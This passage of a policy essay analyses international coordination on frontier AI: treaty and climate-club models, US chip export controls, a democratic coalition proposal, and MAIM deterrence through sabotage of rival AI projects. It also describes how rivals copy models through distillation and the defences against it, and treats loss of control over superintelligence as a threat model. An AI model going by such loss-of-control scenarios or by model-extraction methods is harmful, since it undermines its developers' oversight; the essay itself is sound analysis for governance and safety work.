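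Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other countries to ratify because of the treaty's trade restrictions. This strengthens the case that the trade ban mattered, though it doesn't show that the ban would have worked without the fund for poorer countries.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Assuming identical states simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out large differences in size and trade. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested penalties in a model built from actual figures for output, emissions and trade. Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on each product's carbon content, which would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates,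 so a tariff on that electricity would put almost no pressure on its coal plants.

The model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries. Nordhaus ran it for four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%, or 44 combinations. For each combination, a computer picked groups of regions at random and checked whether they would gain by joining or leaving the coalition, until it found no group that would. This test is stricter than Barrett's, which checks only whether a single state would gain by doing so.

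| Carbon price per ton of CO2 | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

In Nordhaus's model, at a carbon price of $25 and with the other rich countries already inside, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion by joining, mostly because it would collect tariffs instead of paying them. Nordhaus also ran the model starting from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out, and every run ended with no cooperation.

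At a carbon price of $100, the club fails because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive, while the tariff costs non-members no more than before. Most regions would rather pay the tariff than join. With few members, the tariff applies in only a few markets, which makes staying out even cheaper.

The favourable results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus would prevent retaliation by amending trade law in advance. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would lack credibility, because retaliating is the best response for a country facing a tariff. They add that the computer search obscures how hard it might be for governments to reach the good outcome when a bad one is also stable. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled two dissimilar groups of countries and found that an embargo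 on free riders could stabilise a treaty in some cases but was unnecessary, useless or even harmful in others. Nordhaus offered the club as an extended example rather than a proposal, and warned that it could damage the world trading system.

Nordhaus excluded payments to states for joining, although they sound safer than penalties, because some members could always gain by changing how the gains are divided. If three regions share 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Barrett nevertheless thinks that penalties often need to be combined with payments, since it would be unfair to punish a poor country for declining a cost it cannot bear.

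### How well the models fit AI

A stable coalition of two or three countries is a poor result for a problem that involves nearly 200. It is less of a concern for frontier AI, because a coalition of just the United States and China would cover most of the computing power. Barrett also stresses that cooperation between two states is much easier than cooperation among three or more. These advantages disappear if either country refuses to join, or if cheaper training lets many more countries build dangerous systems.

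Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) classifies global goods by how they depend on each country's contribution, which affects what one state's restraint is worth if another state carries on. Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort. A review of the book notes that this effort could go ahead without Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest participant, because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives.

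The ten-state example has a very different result for a good of this second type. Suppose each state gets 10 if all ten hold back and nothing if even one does not. A state that expects the other nine to hold back now chooses between 6.5 and 0, so it has no reason to free ride and joins without any penalty. But this works only if every state believes in the danger. A state that doesn't will stay out, and the other nine will each lose 3.5 and gain nothing. Penalties of 0.5 from each of nine members, 4.5 in all, could still persuade a state that merely doubts the danger, since it loses only 3.5 by holding back. They would probably not persuade a government that expected AI to make it dominant.

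If a single holdout can build a catastrophic system, AI safety looks much more like eradicating polio than limiting climate change. Partial membership could still delay a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each unrestrained state had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With ten such states, the yearly risk would be about 65%. With one, it would be 10%, and the total risk would take ten years to reach 65%. The delay would be valuable if members used it to learn how to control such systems or to persuade the holdout to join. It would be much shorter if the holdout were one of the two leading AI powers, because states are far from equally likely to build a dangerous system. For lesser harms, such as AI-assisted fraud or hacking, each country's restraint probably helps a little whatever the others do, so the total-effort model fits better.

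Barrett (2012), in *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes*, argues that when scientists cannot locate a catastrophic threshold, states are tempted to set too weak a collective target, pledge less than even that target requires, and then do less than they pledged. An AI regime would face the same problem with any limit on training compute, because no experiment can safely establish the size at which a training run becomes dangerous. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his climate-club model and thought they might make coalitions unstable when several countries move at once.

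Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter members from leaving can also deter cheating without further measures, since cheating is never more profitable than leaving. This holds only if the other members notice the cheating, and the Soviet bioweapons programme shows that they may not.

Nordhaus's $100 case is probably the closest of the 44 to AI. A state that gives up frontier AI may forgo much of its future growth and military strength, and it loses more by holding back if a rival keeps advancing. This effect appears in models of AI races but not in climate models. A tariff of a few per cent does not increase with that loss. The penalty from withholding AI chips might, because a holdout loses more without them as AI becomes more valuable.

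## Denying chips and keeping an allied lead, 2022–2026

The United States started withholding AI chips from China out of a stated concern about China's military modernisation, not as a substitute for a treaty. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released rules that restricted how China could buy, make and develop advanced semiconductors, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* also cited military modernisation when the bureau tightened the rules a year later.

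People concerned about dangerous AI have since built a strategy on these controls. Democracies would use them to stay ahead of China, devote part of that lead to making AI safer, and negotiate from a stronger position. The strategy doesn't require China to sign a treaty, so it would still be available if treaty talks failed.

### The alliance proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such an alliance in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the remaining rivals would eventually prefer the same bargain to competing.

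Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Cheap Chinese data centres then spread through poorer countries, and Chinese government hackers have AI nearly as good as the defenders'.

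Anthropic has a financial stake in this argument. It sells frontier models, and a policy that holds back its Chinese competitors, which give many of theirs away, would help its business. In early June 2026 it also filed draft papers for a stock market listing (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The chipmaker Nvidia has the opposite interest and has lobbied to sell more to China. Claims from either company about how well the controls work need checking against figures from other sources.

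### How the strategy is meant to work

The fullest version of this strategy is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The firms that control the main chokepoints are all in democracies, so the coalition could impose a heavy penalty on outsiders from the start. The climate clubs that economists have modelled, by contrast, need many members before their tariffs hurt.

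Amodei suggests that members also share the benefits of AI, for example by coordinating their rules on medicines so that AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner. Members would defend one another against AI-assisted attacks and apply compatible safety tests to frontier models. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but thinks the coalition would be worth having even if some governments never did.

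Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to discuss safety. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union did not agree to it even though only the United States had the bomb.

The vaguest part of the strategy is how the coalition would use its lead. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies would rush out models without proper tests and governments would be afraid to regulate, so a lead should make caution easier. But in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody is using it to slow down. Amodei is more explicit in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

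### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Most estimates of the US–China gap measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. A government planning a pause needs to know instead how long China will take to reach the present American level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this second figure is a forecast and much less certain. The two figures are equal only if China makes the same progress as quickly as the United States did.

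Suppose the leader is g months ahead and the follower moves at speed s, where 1 is the leader's speed before slowing down. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after g/s months. If the leader continues at a reduced speed r, the follower catches up after g/(s − r) months, or never if r is at least s.

| Gap at the start | Follower's speed | Months to parity if the leader stops | If the leader stops and a theft closes 3 months of the gap | If the leader continues at half speed |
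|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Unchanged | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 months | Halved | 14 | 8 | Never |
| 18 months | Unchanged | 18 | 15 | 36 |

If the leader is seven months ahead and the follower's speed doesn't change, the leader can pause for at most seven months before the follower catches up. Chip controls that halved the follower's speed would extend that limit to 14 months. To finish three months ahead, the leader would have to restart after four months in the first case and eight in the second. If automated AI research doubled the follower's speed, the original seven months would shrink to three and a half. Theft of the leader's newest model could eliminate the lead immediately.

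The assumption of a constant speed is doubtful, because some of China's speed comes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage and copying. They argue that the useful question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who can catch up if the leader slows down but then has to face the wind.

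ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. It also considers a rule requiring companies to test new models for an extra six months before release. Chinese labs learn from released models, so they would have to wait about six months longer for new ones, and the gap might barely change. The rule wouldn't slow development inside the American companies, however. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could regulate its own companies to some extent without China's agreement.

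### How large the gap is

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Other assessments are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it compared the model to the best American ones, but the US and British governments jointly judged Kimi K3 to be closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, says Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

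Gaps measured in points are harder to interpret because they don't show how many months China would need to close them. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, a shortfall of 3%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese model later scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best American model scored 65, a shortfall of 28%.

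Public release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

### What the chip controls have done

ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on compute alone, the institute estimates that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. That is a little over three months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio.

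On that scale, halving China's compute once would set it back by about three months. The 14-month pause requires halving China's speed, which a single cut wouldn't do because speed depends on how fast compute grows. A coalition that wanted a lasting effect would have to keep restricting China's supply of new chips and of the machines that make them.

China's own AI chip production is small and may fall further behind. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that projects Huawei will make only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, half the 2026 figure. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Memory is one bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

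TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, but both governments have largely excluded Nvidia from that market. 80,000 Hours still expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, counting older purchases, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce heard in August that Beijing might relax this, but still thought deliveries were highly uncertain. Demand for the H200 was weak largely because of official policy. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are normally used for gaming and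 design, and fall just under the export limits.

China gets more chips through smuggling. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. In another case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, in 2024, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But pressure on transit countries seems to work. After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. That figure covers only recorded trade, and some traffic may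 have moved to other routes.

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, because the rules covered sales and apparently let Chinese companies use the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented capacity could reach a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

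### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. If the centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs the licence. Centres that already serve them must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from these countries.

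The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Barnett estimates that a frontier training run takes at least 10,000, so the limit is low enough to cover one. It also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a run between sites. Its effect will depend on whether data centres identify their customers' real owners.

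The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. BIS now maintains that its ban has covered such rentals since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Four days before the rule came out, three Republican committee chairmen asked Congress to add that bill and three other chip bills to the annual defence act, National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports.

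Early reports suggest the pressure on rentals is having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused data-centre capacity in the region. On the scale above, though, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by less than a month and a half. The leading labs could lose a larger share of their compute, since they may rely more on rentals.

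### Copying the leader's models

Based on compute alone, the gap would be about 13 months, nearly twice the measured one. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference mainly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves the developer much of the computing power that the stronger model's maker used on trial and error.

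Distillation works within a single company. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% (Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). The same article cites Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

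The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth about six and a half months to China, as much as quadrupling its chips. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments. If it is roughly right, stopping distillation would widen the gap far more than the new rule on rentals.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. A rival can train on those and check the results by running tests. Coding is also the ability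 the leader would most want to protect, because a model that codes well can help to improve AI.

Distillation is much less useful for overtaking a leader than for catching up. Of the three ways Epoch AI lists for labs with little compute to keep up, only finding better algorithms and data faster than richer rivals could put them ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part because copying Anthropic's Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). If the leader paused, a follower relying on distillation would therefore catch up quickly and then slow down, unless it had meanwhile learned to innovate.

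### Objections and replies

Chip controls may speed up the self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. TrendForce finds that China has accelerated work on its own supply chain. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the analyst Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese labs have reorganised around the chip shortage and that it is no longer a crisis for them. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before 2022 and still produces few advanced ones. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports this reply by suggesting that China would pursue self-sufficiency even if Washington sold it more chips.

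Judging by the production figures, the controls should work for the next few years. Their long-term drawback is that a treaty will be harder to negotiate, because the coalition will have less to offer or withhold once China can make enough advanced chips.

A country may also use its lead to race rather than to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian writes that when benchmarks show China behind, people point instead to its electricity, data or engineers. Much of this is weaker than it sounds. For example, abundant power cannot replace missing chips, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But if the fear of China doesn't depend on the size of the gap, widening the gap won't relieve it. American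 companies have been about seven months ahead on average since 2023 and have not used the time to pause.

The physicist Max Tegmark objected to Amodei's 2024 proposal on related grounds, arguing that a democracy could also lose control of superintelligence. Anthropic answers that a close race would be less safe than a comfortable lead. That is plausible, but a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Governments could decide in advance what size of gap would trigger a slowdown, but neither Anthropic's two scenarios nor Amodei's June essay proposes such a threshold. The lead would be most valuable, and most tempting to keep, when transformative AI arrives, which Anthropic expects by 2028.

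The term "democracies" leaves unclear which countries belong to the coalition. Amodei would require members to have safeguards against AI-powered repression, including limits on what governments can learn by buying people's data in bulk. He says American law still permits such purchases, so the United States, the coalition's leading member, would have to change its laws to qualify. In actual US policy, BIS judges Brazil and Indonesia by the risk that chips will reach China, so the November rule requires licences for chip exports to both countries even though they are democracies.

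Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to a closed group under any definition. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and inspectors would have no access to the places where distrust is greatest. Countries that had no part in writing the rules would also have less reason to follow them. Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification now. That work could proceed alongside the coalition, although China would have to let inspectors in while the coalition was trying to hold it back. Amodei's willingness to admit new members helps with smaller states that want chips, but it offers much less to the Chinese government, which would have to give up forms of control it considers essential.

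A growing lead could also provoke an attack. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI fighting one without it to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. A government that expected to be the weaker side might think the coalition was seeking a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to impose its will on all others. Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, and that there is no point at which one side wins the competition for good. But the advantage can deter a rival only once it exists. While the coalition is still building it, a rival has the most to gain from stopping it, for instance by attacking the data centres where the leader trains its models.

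## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage, 2025–2026

Some researchers think this fear of attack could restrain all the AI powers. If each knew the others could wreck its most dangerous projects, perhaps none would start one. The arrangement would not need a treaty, so it could begin even if the powers refused to negotiate.

One of the idea's two forerunners came in 2022, when Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked what a state could do on learning that a rival would probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept this, negotiate an agreement on how the rival would use the AI, or threaten coercion, from sanctions and clandestine operations up to military strikes. Belfield expected that sanctions and clandestine operations would only delay a determined rival, and worried that each step would lead to the next. An agreement seemed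 to Belfield the least bad choice.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence invites attack. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, Katzke and Futerman argued, a rival would see the leading project as a threat to its survival, since superintelligence might let the leader disarm the rival's nuclear forces. The rival might therefore strike first and hope to keep the fighting limited. The leader would avoid this only if the rival failed to grasp the stakes (which contradicts the assumptions), if the leader could keep an enormous project secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race, in which case the leader might well lose. They concluded that states should agree on restraint and verify it.

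### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), based on the same danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival project that sought AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage such attempts.

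The argument is based on the same fear of being overpowered, which no promise of good behaviour would remove, and on the danger that the leader might lose control of its system. It is also based on the view that large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, so a frightened rival would have both the motive and the means to interfere.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) identifies automated AI research as the clearest danger sign. At that stage, a huge fleet of AI systems would design the next generation without people, rather than just help human researchers.

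The responses would form an escalation ladder, a graded series that a state often announces in advance. The ladder starts with covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI facilities, and ends with wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious.

The authors expect some of this to happen whether or not anyone plans it. Their recommendations are meant to make it less likely to end in war:

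- Governments discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, and revise those red lines as the technology changes.
- They put large AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival would read as preparation for a bid.
- They let rivals see more of what they are doing, eventually through inspections.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

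The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation, but the two are less alike than they sound.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state watches for | Missiles in flight | Research and training inside another country's data centres |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
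| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How soon harm follows the trigger | Within hours | Months to years, according to defenders; possibly days or weeks, according to critics |
| Whether the side hit by the response can recover | Not in any time that matters | Often, by replacing equipment and resuming work |
| How sure the response is to work | Very sure | Unknown |

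Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear trigger, a known attacker and an arsenal that survives a first strike. They find all seven missing or doubtful in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require an arsenal that can survive superintelligence, and that a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

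That deals with the surviving arsenal, but it is less convincing about the attacker's identity, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to signal that the target has crossed a line. A company whose data centre fails may not know that anyone attacked it, let alone which government objected or what it wanted. Acting in advance also makes the other weaknesses worse, because a government that pre-empts has to trust a forecast instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

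The mathematics of a first strike helps explain why MAIM's authors rely on pre-emption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worth launching only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the cost of the strike. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. With a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, victory has to be worth about 12. With a 10% chance it has to be worth 910. Hidden submarines and mobile missiles keep π low, so neither side attacks and waiting is safe.

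In the same model, waiting is unsafe for the follower in an AI race. If the leader succeeds, the follower loses almost everything and cannot retaliate with a second strike. If the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers the same catastrophe. The follower can influence the outcome only before the project is finished.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would lose their value so completely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a prepared nuclear power. An attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and find other ways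 to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a secure arsenal would protect a nuclear power from conquest at much less risk than attacking its rival's data centres, though it wouldn't help against an AI that nobody controlled.

Leaders might not believe this, however. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to attack.

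### Seeing the danger in time

A state can only threaten to stop an AI project it can detect. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not how capable the models inside are or what the owner intends to do with them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that monitoring is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. David Abecassis explains part of the reason in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and its abilities can grow considerably after the main training run. Foreign spies would have to judge those abilities from incomplete information.

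Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could do better. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, think military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe have the stronger argument as long as companies develop frontier models for sale. A government-run project on dedicated sites would be easier to recognise, but probably also more secretive.

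Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create the problem. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway, and that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state would need that access to know when to carry out the threat, and suggests that it might have to threaten other assets first, which would amount to blackmail and be hard to keep limited. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would have poor visibility with or without MAIM, but a government that misjudges a rival's project does more damage if its policy is to attack.

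It is also unclear where the red line lies. Automated AI research can arrive in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation, rather than as a single event. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering depended on coding agents. That dependence grew through a long series of better products, with no single announcement that a rival could have treated as the line.

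Deterrence can work without an exact red line. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and that nobody has brought down the US power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that Russian aircraft near NATO territory keep some distance even though Russia can't know exactly what would get one shot down. But in both examples, the state being deterred knows it is doing something hostile. An AI company that improves its research tools every month may not think it is approaching anyone's limit, and the government that oversees it may not be paying attention.

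Analysts also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis thinks it plausible that automated research could produce decisive capabilities too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months to years, but concede that states would need to draw their red lines earlier if the interval proved too short.

A race that lasts years could be a problem in itself. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. MAIM would prolong that period. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection, arguing that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. His argument supports MAIM if MAIM really slows AI development, while Kreps's makes openness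 between rivals much more important to it.

### How much sabotage would delay a project

Today's frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level on a five-level security scale, and that reaching the top two would take much more than a few months.

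Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune (2026)). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supplies, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region went offline and that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. Banks and payment services in the region suffered outages (Kahn (2026)). Ten days after the strikes, Amazon had still not restored normal service.

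The episode supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, and the harm to banks supports MAIM's case for keeping AI facilities apart from civilian services. The episode is weak evidence for the rest of the theory. The strikes hit commercial cloud centres and aren't known to have set back any frontier model. Iran was already at war, so they do not show whether a threat in peacetime would have changed anyone's plans. The sites were also in Gulf states without nuclear weapons, and an attack on data centres inside the United States or China would carry very different risks.

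Cyberattacks are less provocative, but their record is mixed. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely used cyberattacks to do severe, well-targeted damage in wartime. Developers also save versions of a model as they build it, so they can resume from an earlier one after an attack.

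War games give a similar impression. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, teams play governments such as the United States and China. Its developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and that this concern has grown over time (Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025)). Abecassis reports that in two series of exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even open strikes, stopped development.

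These games can show what people might try, but not how well it would work, because whoever runs the exercise decides how much damage an attack does. Players also know that nobody will die if they misjudge a rival.

A delay could still matter. If the American lead is about seven months, the average since 2023, a six-month setback would cut it to one month, provided China kept working at its usual speed. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, MAIM's defenders argue that stealing a rival's model can also count as an attack under MAIM, because it narrows the gap. If both countries sabotage each other equally, the gap may stay the same while both lose time, which would be closer to a disorderly slowdown.

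Delay is much less likely to *deter*. Suppose a government would gain G if its bid for dominance succeeded, and would lose C if sabotage stopped it. Ignoring other ways to fail, the bid is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is greater than

G/(G + C).

Sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time if the gain is nine times the loss, and more than 99% of the time if the gain is 99 times the loss. C may also be small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Giving up saves it little more than the money it would have spent.

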